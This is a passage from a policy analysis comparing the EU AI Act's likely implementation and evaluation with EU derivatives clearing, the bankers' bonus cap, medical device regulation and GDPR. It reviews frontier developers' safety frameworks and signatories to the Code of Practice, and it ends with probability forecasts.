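The series includes no period before the clearing duty, which already applied to the largest dealers in early 2017. The cleared share of credit derivatives hardly changed until 2018 and then jumped by 16 points, but UK firms dropped out of the data in between, so the jump may reflect Brexit more than a change in clearing. Comparisons are safest within the periods before and after this break. Interest-rate clearing rose by 23 points in the first period and by 6 points in the second.

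The Central Bank of Ireland presents the rise in clearing during 2017 as proof that the duty to clear was effective. The rise is good evidence that traders changed their behaviour, but other rules also encouraged clearing by requiring banks to hold more capital and collateral against many contracts that don't go through a clearing house.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the largest economies, worked with three other international bodies to examine whether these rules together had made clearing worthwhile for different kinds of firm. The consultation version of their report, *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018), found that capital, margin and clearing rules had given dealers and their larger, more active clients reasons to clear, according to Mondaq. Some other clients had weaker reasons and possibly less access to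 clearing.

The gap among smaller clients probably adds little to the danger of a crisis. ESMA reported that investment firms, banks and clearing houses held more than 85 percent of the market by value at the end of 2018. The firms most able to spread a crisis were therefore largely the ones with reasons to clear.

The FSB evaluated incentives to clear, and nobody has measured how much less likely a crisis has become. The case that clearing made the system safer rests on the share of contracts that are cleared and the arithmetic of netting. That is a strong case that clearing reduced the danger of one bank's failure bringing down its trading partners, but clearing also created other dangers.

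### The costs of clearing

Clearing concentrates risk in a few clearing houses. If one failed, it would hit all its members at once, and they might have nowhere else to move their contracts quickly. Some of the risk is also outside the EU's control. According to ESMA, contracts between a party in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and one in the UK made up 52 percent of the market by value at the end of 2022.

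Collateral calls are a more immediate problem, because they grow when prices swing most. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, clearing houses demanded much more collateral from traders. Some investors had to sell assets to raise the cash while many others were selling too, which pushed prices down further. Central banks then intervened heavily, so nobody can know how markets would have coped without them.

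Energy companies had a similar problem in 2022. Suppose a power company has agreed to sell a million megawatt-hours of next winter's electricity at €100 each, and the market price rises to €300. Its contract has lost €200 million. The electricity it will produce has gained as much in value, but the clearing house requires the €200 million in cash now, months before customers pay for the power. When gas and electricity prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland and Sweden offered their power companies emergency loans or guarantees. The European Commission temporarily let energy firms use bank guarantees in place of some of the cash.

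Clearing therefore replaced part of the danger that a trading partner won't pay with the danger that a healthy firm will run out of cash. The exchange is probably worthwhile, since governments and central banks can lend cash to a healthy firm more easily than they can untangle a failed one. However, an evaluator who looked only at the share of cleared contracts would have missed the danger of cash shortages.

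### The cap on bankers' bonuses

The EU's cap on bankers' bonuses had a weaker result. Since 2014, a banker's bonus can't exceed their fixed pay, or twice that amount if shareholders agree. Lawmakers believed large bonuses had encouraged recklessness before the crisis, because bankers shared in the gains from a gamble but not the losses.

In *Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union* (2013), the economist Kevin J. Murphy predicted that fixed pay would rise significantly and that bankers would have more reason, not less, to take excessive risks.

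His prediction about fixed pay came true. Two Bank of England analysts studied six major banks and found that the cap led them to raise fixed pay and left total pay unchanged, according to Fortune (2022). Suppose a banker earned €500,000 in fixed pay and a €1.5 million bonus. Under the cap, the bank can pay €1 million of each. The total is still €2 million in a good year, but in a year without a bonus the banker now gets €1 million instead of €500,000, so the bank has a larger wage bill when it is losing money.

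Whether risk-taking rose under the bonus cap is still in dispute. *Study on Europe's top bankers*, from the German economic research institute IWH, reports that executives sometimes took more risk when performance pay played a smaller role. Michael Koetter, one of the researchers, compared higher fixed pay to insurance, since bankers receive it whether or not they succeed. The study didn't support the banks' warning that the cap would drive away executives in general, as only chief executives of poorly performing banks left more often.

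Another study, by the Bank of England, found that the cap could help curb excessive risk-taking (Jones 2020, reporting for Reuters). The two results are compatible because a cap reduces the banker's gain from a successful gamble, while higher fixed pay reduces the loss from a failed one, and either effect could be larger at a given bank. Economists who model bonus caps also disagree, and some expect a cap to work mainly where the rest of banking regulation is weak.

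Britain removed the cap after leaving the EU, which gave researchers a new way to test its effects. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) uses this change and states that no empirical evidence shows pay restrictions to be necessary or sufficient to limit bank risk. That seems too strong given the Bank of England's earlier study, but the question remains open more than ten years after the cap took effect.

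Judged on compliance, the cap on bankers' bonuses would have counted as a success, because bonuses fell relative to fixed pay as the law required. The ratio of bonuses to fixed pay was precise and easy to check, but it was only weakly linked to the danger.

### The Act's safety duties for the most capable models

The AI Act's safety duties for advanced models could produce the same problem. They apply to models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that threshold in under 12 days. The threshold measures the size of a training run, so it is only a rough guide to danger. The provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't have the most advanced abilities, and the Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

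Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice turns these duties into more specific commitments. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would push the leading developers towards "measurably safer practices".

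A company that signs the EU Code of Practice writes a safety framework, which describes the dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the company must test for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It also sends the AI Office a safety report for each model.

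Each commitment can be met on paper without making anyone safer, so compliance and outcome need different evidence:

| Commitment | Evidence of compliance | Evidence that the danger fell |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on development and release by whether the risk is acceptable | A record of the decision and its reasons | The company delays or changes a model because of test results |
| Reduce risks throughout the model's life | A list of safeguards | Skilled attackers need much longer to get past them |
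| Protect the model against theft | A list of security controls | Hired intruders fail in realistic tests |
| Assign responsibility for risk | An organisation chart and a budget | A risk officer overrules a product team |

Commitment 8, on responsibility for risks, shows how much interpretation the code still needs. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how providers should read the commitment, with a detailed checklist covering who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks the risks. The checklist will make compliance easier to judge, but a company could satisfy every item and still accept a dangerous risk.

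### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and no leading Chinese developer is on the list. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

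Many of the 22 signatories don't make models with systemic risk, so the chapter covers fewer companies than the full list. But the signatories include most of the leading American developers, and those that didn't sign must still meet the Act's duties in another way.

### What developers already did

The leading developers had safety frameworks before the code existed. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic described the code's frameworks as building on its own policy. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) likewise presents the code as an extension of the company's earlier work.

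Both companies have an interest in appearing to have acted first, but the dates support them. Counting the companies that have a safety framework would therefore overstate the code's effect, because the count would include frameworks that existed before the code.

The content of the frameworks is a better test, and most were weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the immaturity of the science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

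All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audit, although the code requires signatories to name someone to provide independent assurance, with support from internal audit.

These scores measure published documents, so they may understate or overstate what companies do. Two other factors also affect the ranking: the researchers deliberately set a high bar, and their organisation had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Neither is likely to account for the large gap between the median and the best available practice.

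The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, compared the code with company frameworks and found no mention of audits in those of Meta and xAI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute concluded that company practices fell short of emerging standards, including the code.

Companies have also kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which they did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models against theft. Companies will probably comply first with the parts of the code that cost least, and these may not be the parts that reduce the danger most.

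### What has changed since the code

OpenAI provides the best evidence that the code changed something. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four main risk areas they looked for, which are close to the code's four compulsory dangers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to show how its practices matched the code and California's law on advanced AI (OpenAI 2026). It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The match with the code's list is unlikely to be a coincidence, though adding manipulation to a framework doesn't show that the company tests for it any better.

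Other changes weakened safety commitments. On 31 July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Three weeks later it published the final version of its framework, which was weaker than the February draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" throughout.

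Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, published less than two months after Google signed, was also less specific in places. An earlier version defined one danger threshold as speeding up AI research to, for example, twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version used only the phrase "historical rates". It also allowed the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

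Signatories to the code are asked to explain every change to their framework, but the public versions contained no clear reasons for the changes. The companies may have explained them privately to the AI Office.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It explained its reasons at length. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises. The index also makes a crude comparison possible between signatories and other developers:

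| Developer | Signed the safety chapter | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F |
| Meta | No | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F |

None of the four signatories that were graded twice improved their grades, while one of the four other developers did. If signing had made companies much safer, these grades should show some sign of it.

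The comparison is still weak evidence against the code. The grades are the opinions of seven experts, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Reviewers may also expect more as models grow more powerful, so a company could improve and keep the same grade. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises openly published models. Its failing grade also partly reflects the lack of a public framework, but Mistral may have given the AI Office one without publishing it. The index's evidence stops in June 2026, two months before the Office could begin enforcement.

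California's law makes it harder to isolate the code's effect. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic published its "Frontier Compliance Framework" to comply. If a developer improves its framework in 2027, evaluators will find it hard to tell whether the code or California's law caused the improvement. Companies' existing practices may also have shaped the laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the US state laws on advanced AI that passed were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did.

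Better documents may not change decisions. In February 2026 Google released an updated mode of its Gemini model that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where the standard version had scored 31.1 percent. Google had promised in its framework to run new safety evaluations for any "material increase in performance". Model Republic asked whether Google had published any, and a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on the older model (*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Nobody outside Google was responsible for deciding before release whether the mode required new evaluations.

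### Measures that could show an effect

A useful measure has to reflect the danger as well as the safeguards. Suppose a model's safeguards let through 5 percent of 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. A year later, better safeguards let through only 1 percent, but a more popular model attracts 10,000 attempts. The number of successful attempts has then doubled from 50 to 100. If the newer model is also more capable, each success is more dangerous.

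Three kinds of evidence would help show whether the rules reduced the danger. Evaluators could use the same test each year to record how long skilled attackers need to get past a model's safeguards. They could report how many models outsiders had tested before the company began using them widely in its own work. They could also run "uplift" trials, which compare how well people perform a step towards a dangerous goal with and without the model. An uplift trial comes closest to measuring the danger, but the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that no company had run one for the flagship models in its index.

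These measures work only if developers report them in the same way. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that companies' biological risk tests are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also found limited information about how companies respond to new findings after release.

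Definitions are another obstacle. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office enforces the rules using definitions of safety that providers partly set themselves. Lena wants a public list of the choices behind each safety claim, such as when a company decided to stop testing, but wouldn't require companies to make particular choices. Such a list would be cheap and would make claims easier to compare. It wouldn't replace a common test, because two companies can disclose their choices fully and still produce figures that aren't comparable.

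AI evaluators have one advantage over financial supervisors, because a developer that has kept an old model can test it again with today's methods. Supervisors cannot rerun the derivatives market of 2011 to see how it would have behaved with clearing houses. The AI Office could use its evaluation powers to build a baseline from versions released before August 2025, though it would still have to find the staff.

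### What the Act's own evaluation will collect

As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a full evaluation by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. By the 2029 deadline, the duties for general-purpose models will have applied for four years, and the AI Office will have had its powers for three.

A narrower report, due a year earlier, must cover in particular the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose, the standards adopted, and the number of companies entering the market. The Commission must also evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and resources. This information is useful, but none of it measures whether models became less dangerous.

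The Commission can do more than the minimum. The AI Office will hold several years of safety reports on the leading models, and it could add results from its own tests. But it would have to start collecting comparable figures soon, because without an early baseline it would be hard to show any change in a 2029 report.

### Forecasts: the first full evaluation

The first forecast is about whether the evaluation will contain a useful intermediate measure.

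- **Question.** Will the Commission's first full evaluation give figures for two dates at least a year apart on how developers reduce risks from the most capable models, or how well their safeguards work? The share of models that outsiders tested before release would count. Numbers of signatories, documents or fines wouldn't. The question is void if the Commission hasn't published the evaluation by 31 December 2030.
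- **Base rate.** Official evaluators used a repeated measure of firms' behaviour in 2 of 3 financial cases, which gives 60 percent. The FSB looked at changes in clearing, and ESMA compared the number of analysts before and after MiFID II. The Commission's review of financial reporting had no comparable series.
- **Adjustments.** The financial evaluators could use existing data in a common format, while AI developers still test in different ways, which takes off 20 points. There are so few developers that even an average could reveal one company's results, which takes off 5. Another 5 come off because Article 112 doesn't ask for such figures.
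- **Probability.** 30 percent.

The second forecast sets a higher bar, a measured reduction in danger.

- **Question.** Will the same evaluation give a numerical estimate of how much the Act reduced any systemic risk from general-purpose models? The estimate must compare the result with what would have happened without the Act. The question is void on the same condition.
- **Base rate.** None of the 3 financial evaluations estimated how much a law had reduced the danger it targeted, which gives 20 percent. That is too high for something so difficult, as the unsettled evidence on the bonus cap shows after more than a decade, so the forecast starts at 10.
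- **Adjustments.** The abilities of AI models change much faster than the risks in a derivatives market, so a reduction would be harder to separate from everything else. This takes off 5 points. The overlap with California's law changes nothing, because financial evaluators also had to deal with several reforms at once.
- **Probability.** 5 percent.

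## How far the comparison with finance holds

Most of the forecasts so far start from a count of financial laws. That is an argument by analogy, and it needs reasons for expecting AI rules to turn out like financial ones. The argument has four premises:

1. The same institutions write and supervise both kinds of law.
2. The problems came from the way the EU makes and applies laws, and not from finance itself.
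3. AI companies will respond to new duties much as financial firms did.
4. AI changes slowly enough for the timing seen in finance to carry over.

If one premise fails, only the forecasts that rest on it are in doubt. Comparisons with two other areas of EU law help to test the forecasts. The rules on medical devices share the AI Act's product-safety design, and GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is similarly broad because it covers almost any organisation that handles personal data.

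### Who writes and supervises the rules

The Commission, Parliament and Council made all of these laws, but the laws differ more in how they are supervised. In finance, three EU agencies had coordinated national supervisors for years before SFDR and DORA arrived. The AI Act relies on many more authorities, most of them new to the subject. In Ireland, for example, ten agencies and departments enforce the 20 product laws in Annex I and nine other bodies protect fundamental rights, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025). Authorities for existing product laws meet in EU-wide groups, one for each sector, but Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new areas in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, would get their own groups.

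This objection matters less for delays, because late rules and postponed dates arise before any supervisor has acted. The premise therefore holds for lawmaking, and also for banks' credit-scoring systems, which financial supervisors will oversee. Elsewhere, authorities will probably enforce the Act less evenly than the financial record suggests, because financial supervisors were better coordinated.

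### Medical devices had the same trouble

Some problems after 2009 were specific to finance. The EU passed more than 40 laws in quick succession, a few overworked agencies wrote the details, and banks complained whenever American rivals faced lighter rules. If those conditions caused the difficulties with financial laws, laws in other fields should have had fewer.

In 2017 the EU replaced its old medical device directives with two regulations, one on devices from plasters to pacemakers and one on tests of samples such as blood. As under the AI Act, firms can gain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards, and riskier products need a certificate from an outside assessment body. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) covers the first years of both regulations.

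The device regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The regulation on tests began to apply on schedule in May 2022. But both laws set deadlines by which products already on sale had to meet the new requirements, and Parliament and the Council extended those deadlines several times. The riskiest devices now have until December 2027, other devices until December 2028, and some tests until December 2029.

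The main reason was a shortage of assessment bodies. Every body had to be approved again under the new rules, which took 1,041 days on average for devices. Meanwhile, more than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, and the bodies were on course to issue only about 7,000 new ones. By October 2025, eight years after the law's adoption, there were 51 approved bodies for devices, and manufacturers no longer saw capacity as a main problem.

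AI systems inside regulated products could meet the same bottleneck. The duties for these systems start on 2 August 2028, about 600 days after early December 2026. The most recent bodies approved to assess devices took 745 days to win approval, so a body applying now at that pace would be ready more than four months late. The AI Act lets one body check a product under both laws, which should help bodies that already have approval. However, device assessors that wanted to cover more types of product had to repeat the whole approval process, and only three of their nine requests were complete by late 2025. The shortage matters much less for Annex III systems.

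The Commission also found that the extensions gave temporary relief without solving the underlying problems. Raposo, writing on Verfassungsblog, expects the same of the AI Act's postponement.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the medical device rules. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists easier classification for some devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification among the changes. The proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws in Annex I. Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the plan, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The group has a stake in the outcome because its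 members would lose work, but the exemption is a real possibility, since machinery has already left the Act's main regime in a similar way.

The device record is good evidence that the trouble in finance came from how the EU makes laws. In both fields, lawmakers set dates that depended on bodies, databases or standards that didn't exist yet.

The lack of an AI crisis before 2024 is a weak reason to expect more postponement of the AI Act than of the financial laws, which followed a crisis. A crisis creates pressure to keep strict rules, so lawmakers might weaken the AI Act more readily. But the medical device rules also followed a scandal, in which a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone and harmed thousands of women, and Parliament and Council still extended the deadlines. Public alarm may fade well before a law's deadlines arrive.

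### GDPR started on time

GDPR is the best counterexample. It began to apply on 25 May 2018, as its text had said two years earlier. Its design explains much of the difference. As Kaminski and Selbst describe, GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that member states had implemented in very different ways. Most countries therefore already had a data protection authority, and companies already knew the basic duties. Firms could also comply without outside assessors or a set of technical standards. This fits the explanation from the device rules that postponement is more likely when a law can't work without something that others still have to build, as is the case for the high-risk part of the AI Act.

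GDPR enforcement slowed after a quick start, at least against the largest companies. France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after the law began to apply, following complaints from two campaign groups. Later cases against large technology firms mostly went to the authority in the company's EU home country, often Ireland. Ireland's first fine against one of these firms, €450,000 for Twitter, came in December 2020, 31 months after the law began to apply. Campaigners had filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram on GDPR's first day, but these did not lead to fines until January 2023.

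The delay came partly because the home authority, after investigating, has to consult the other authorities concerned, and a European board settles disputes. In 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law to speed up such cases. The AI Office doesn't have this problem, because it alone decides on general-purpose models.

GDPR also gives individuals more power to start a case than the AI Act does. A person can complain to the data protection authority and sue it if its response is unsatisfactory. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the AI Act gives individuals no such right of redress. A rejected job applicant can alert an authority but can't easily force it to act, so AI authorities will have more freedom not to pursue difficult cases.

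The best-known study of GDPR's effect on products is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by the economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many apps have hardly any users, so the exits overstate the loss. The fall in new apps is more serious, because a few of the missing ones would probably have become popular.

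### Whether AI providers will behave like banks

Banks and fund managers need a licence, which they can lose. They had compliance departments and regular contact with supervisors long before the post-crisis laws. Most AI providers have neither, so their first reports will probably be worse than those of financial firms.

Experience with EU law doesn't guarantee good reports. Medical device manufacturers had worked under EU law since the 1990s, and they write clinical reports to show that a device is safe and works. Yet in a survey that the European Commission used for its evaluation, 71 percent of assessment bodies said that more than half of the clinical reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. The assessors may exaggerate, since bad applications give them an excuse for slow certification, but the figure is far above the 10 percent line in the forecast on AI Act reports.

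Unclear duties can also produce too many reports. About a quarter of the manufacturers who answered the Commission's consultation said some of their serious-incident reports had turned out not to meet the criteria. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is also unclear, so AI providers may report too much as well as too little.

Licensing matters even more for product withdrawals. A bank's licence covers a whole line of business, but product law adds a cost for every type of product, so a company can stay in business and drop the products that sell least. Device manufacturers told the Commission that they discontinued products because the revenue didn't justify the cost of approval.

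According to the Commission's figures, manufacturers reported that their latest product certificate of one common type cost about €386,000 on average, and that maintaining it costs about €48,500 a year. A device that earns €40,000 a year before that expense isn't worth keeping.

Most AI providers under Annex III assess their own systems, so they won't pay an assessor, but the survey averages suggest that this removes the smaller part of the cost. Assessors' fees were about €68,000 of the €386,000, and about €16,600 of the yearly cost. The rest was the manufacturer's own work on evidence and documents. These averages can't predict an AI provider's bill, because they come from two surveys with few responses and clinical evidence costs more than most software testing.

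The Commission could not say how many devices had left the market because of the law, since nobody had counted them beforehand and the new EU database was still incomplete. In a 2024 industry survey, 52 percent of manufacturers planned to move their "orphan" devices, which serve patients with rare conditions, to the new rules, while 29 percent planned to move none. Since January 2025, manufacturers have also had to give advance warning of supply interruptions that could harm patients. By late 2025 they had sent about 40 warnings, about a third of them for devices with no alternative. That is fewer than the surveys would suggest, perhaps because many manufacturers can still use the extended deadlines.

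For general-purpose models, GDPR is a more useful comparison than financial regulation because it has already applied to some of the same companies. A few very large firms make the most advanced models, and an average across thousands of banks can't predict what one of those firms will do. Google delayed its Bard chatbot over GDPR and Meta delayed its AI assistant, but both products launched in the EU within a year. These companies were large enough to have a reason to stay and the staff to comply, while small app developers left in large numbers.

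### Whether AI leaves enough time

The hardest premise to defend is that AI changes slowly enough for the comparison to hold. Lewis and colleagues point out that lawmakers had to add the chapter on general-purpose models because large language models might otherwise have fallen outside a framework built for products with a specific purpose.

The comparison with finance still holds for the timing of rules, because officials and committees set the pace. The first harmonised standard reached the Official Journal 41 months after the Commission's request, and rapid progress in AI didn't speed up the committee's work. It may even have slowed it, since drafters had no settled practice to write down. The financial record can help to predict when rules will arrive, but not whether they will still suit the systems they cover.

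Algorithmic trading, which uses software to place orders for shares and other investments, is one example in finance of a technology that changed faster than its rules. Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, describes three generations: fixed "if/then" rules (from about 1980), systems that learn from data (from about 2000), and deep learning (from about 2010). The EU regulated algorithmic trading through MiFID II, which it adopted in 2014 and had not substantially updated when he wrote. He argues that newer systems could learn to manipulate prices in ways that neither their owners nor supervisors understand.

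Azzutti also compares MiFID II's requirements with those of the AI Act for high-risk systems, a category that doesn't include trading software.

| Subject | High-risk systems under the AI Act | Trading software under MiFID II |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Covers the system's whole life and allows some "acceptable" risk | Controls before, during and after trading; the law accepts no level of market manipulation |
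| Testing | Can take place in real conditions, within limits | Must stay separate from live markets |
| Data | Must be relevant, representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible | Hardly any technical requirements |
| Technical documents | A detailed list, for authorities and users | No detailed list |
| Human oversight | People must be able to interpret, overrule and stop the system | Staff must monitor trading and be able to halt it |

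He concludes that the AI Act is generally more demanding and could serve as a model for regulating the riskiest trading software. But he compares only the texts of the two laws, and the AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply, so his comparison can't show which law works better.

Another difference is that MiFID II holds trading firms to account mainly for what happens in the market, while the AI Act regulates how a provider builds and documents a system. *Why Europe Needs a ‘MiFID III’ for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ghetti, Novelli and colleagues, draws the same contrast and favours adding binding AI rules to MiFID II over extending the AI Act's high-risk list to investment services.

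A supervisor can search trading records for signs of manipulation, but no similar record shows that a recruitment tool has treated applicants unfairly. Authorities under the AI Act will find it easier to prove that a document is missing or wrong, so the first fines for high-risk systems will probably be for that. After December 2027 we will be able to compare the two regimes directly, because financial supervisors will apply the AI Act to banks' credit-scoring systems and MiFID II to their trading software.

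### Three classes side by side

| Question | Financial laws | Medical device laws | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the start date hold? | Postponed for 2 of 5 laws, twice each | Postponed for 1 of 2 laws, by a year; both then gave older products more time | Yes |
| How good were firms' reports? | At least 10 percent faulty in 3 of 3 first measurements | 71 percent of assessors found most clinical reports incomplete or inaccurate | No comparable EU-wide figure |
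| Did products or services disappear? | 6 to 10 percent fewer analysts per company after MiFID II; about 900 funds suspended on one platform under PRIIPs | 52 percent of manufacturers planned to move their orphan devices to the new rules | About a third of apps left; new apps fell by half |
| How long did penalties take? | 2 to 4 years for a first penalty | Little enforcement data | Under 8 months for a first large fine; 31 months for Ireland's first fine on a large technology firm |

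If the AI Act follows the pattern of financial or medical device regulation, firms will get extra time to comply and early reports will be poor. If it follows GDPR, the deadlines will hold and fines will come quickly, which neither of the other two precedents would lead us to expect. More products will be withdrawn if it follows GDPR or medical device regulation than if it follows financial regulation, especially small or specialised products.

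The best comparison depends on the question. The device laws are the closest match for high-risk systems on delays and withdrawals, although they cover one sector and mainly physical harm, while the AI Act also protects rights such as equal treatment. GDPR is the closest match for the behaviour of large technology companies. Finance is the most useful comparison for the AI Office, which, like ESMA, supervises a few firms directly.

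### Which forecasts move

Seven of the nine forecasts barely change when the other classes join the count:

- **Second postponement of the Annex III date: still 30 percent.** The device regulation's start date moved once and then held, which changes the record from 2 of 2 to 2 of 3 and the estimate from 75 to 60 percent. The forecast already started lower, at 50. The extra time for older devices doesn't count, because the question excludes relief that covers only products already on sale.
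- **Standards in at least five areas by June 2027: still 30 percent.** GDPR doesn't depend on harmonised standards. The device laws do, and firms had 36 for the main device regulation by October 2025, but that total doesn't show how many were ready at the start.
- **A published total of incident reports: still 35 percent.** Data protection authorities published a total for breach reports within nine months. For devices, the part of the EU database that will hold incident reports was still not in use in late 2025. One quick case and one slow one raise the base rate only from 40 to 43 percent.
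- **Poor quality in the first measured reports: still 75 percent.** The device record makes it 4 of 4, which raises the base rate from 80 to 83 percent.
- **A flagship model withheld over the Act: still 12 percent.** GDPR drove out many small developers, but the large companies mostly delayed their products and then launched them.
- **A fine for a general-purpose model provider by the end of 2028: still 35 percent.** The limit is 29 months. France's fine on Google came well within it and Ireland's on Twitter just outside, so the estimate is 50 or 33 percent depending on which one counts. The financial estimate of 40 lies between them.
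- **A numerical estimate of reduced danger in the first full evaluation: still 5 percent.** The Commission's device evaluation gave no such estimate either, which makes it 0 of 4.

The other two forecasts move.

Including GDPR's early fines raises the forecast chance of a fine for breaching the high-risk requirements by the end of 2029 from 18 to 22 percent. Counting them fully would lift the starting point from 30 to about 42 percent. But data protection authorities existed before GDPR, and the financial count left out MiFID II for the same reason, so the forecast uses only half of that rise and starts at 36 percent. The earlier adjustments lower it to 31 percent, and the chance of another postponement lowers it by about 9 points more, to 22 percent.

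The chance that the evaluation will track how developers reduce risks falls from 30 to 20 percent. The device evaluation compared supervisors' work and the number of reports over time, but had no repeated measure of how well manufacturers controlled risk. Two of four past evaluations, rather than two of three, therefore tracked risk reduction. This lowers the base rate from 60 to 50 percent, and the adjustments stay the same. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because the two evaluations that tracked risk reduction came from the Financial Stability Board and ESMA, while the two that did not came from the Commission, which will write the AI evaluation.

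Extending the comparison from finance to devices and apps matters most for specialised high-risk systems, such as a recruitment tool that a small company sells to a few dozen employers. A forecast based on finance alone would be that the EU loses less than a tenth of such products. When devices and apps are included, a better estimate is between a tenth and a third, with the smallest products most at risk. The loss would build up over several years because systems already on sale are exempt. The first sign would be a fall in new products after December 2027.
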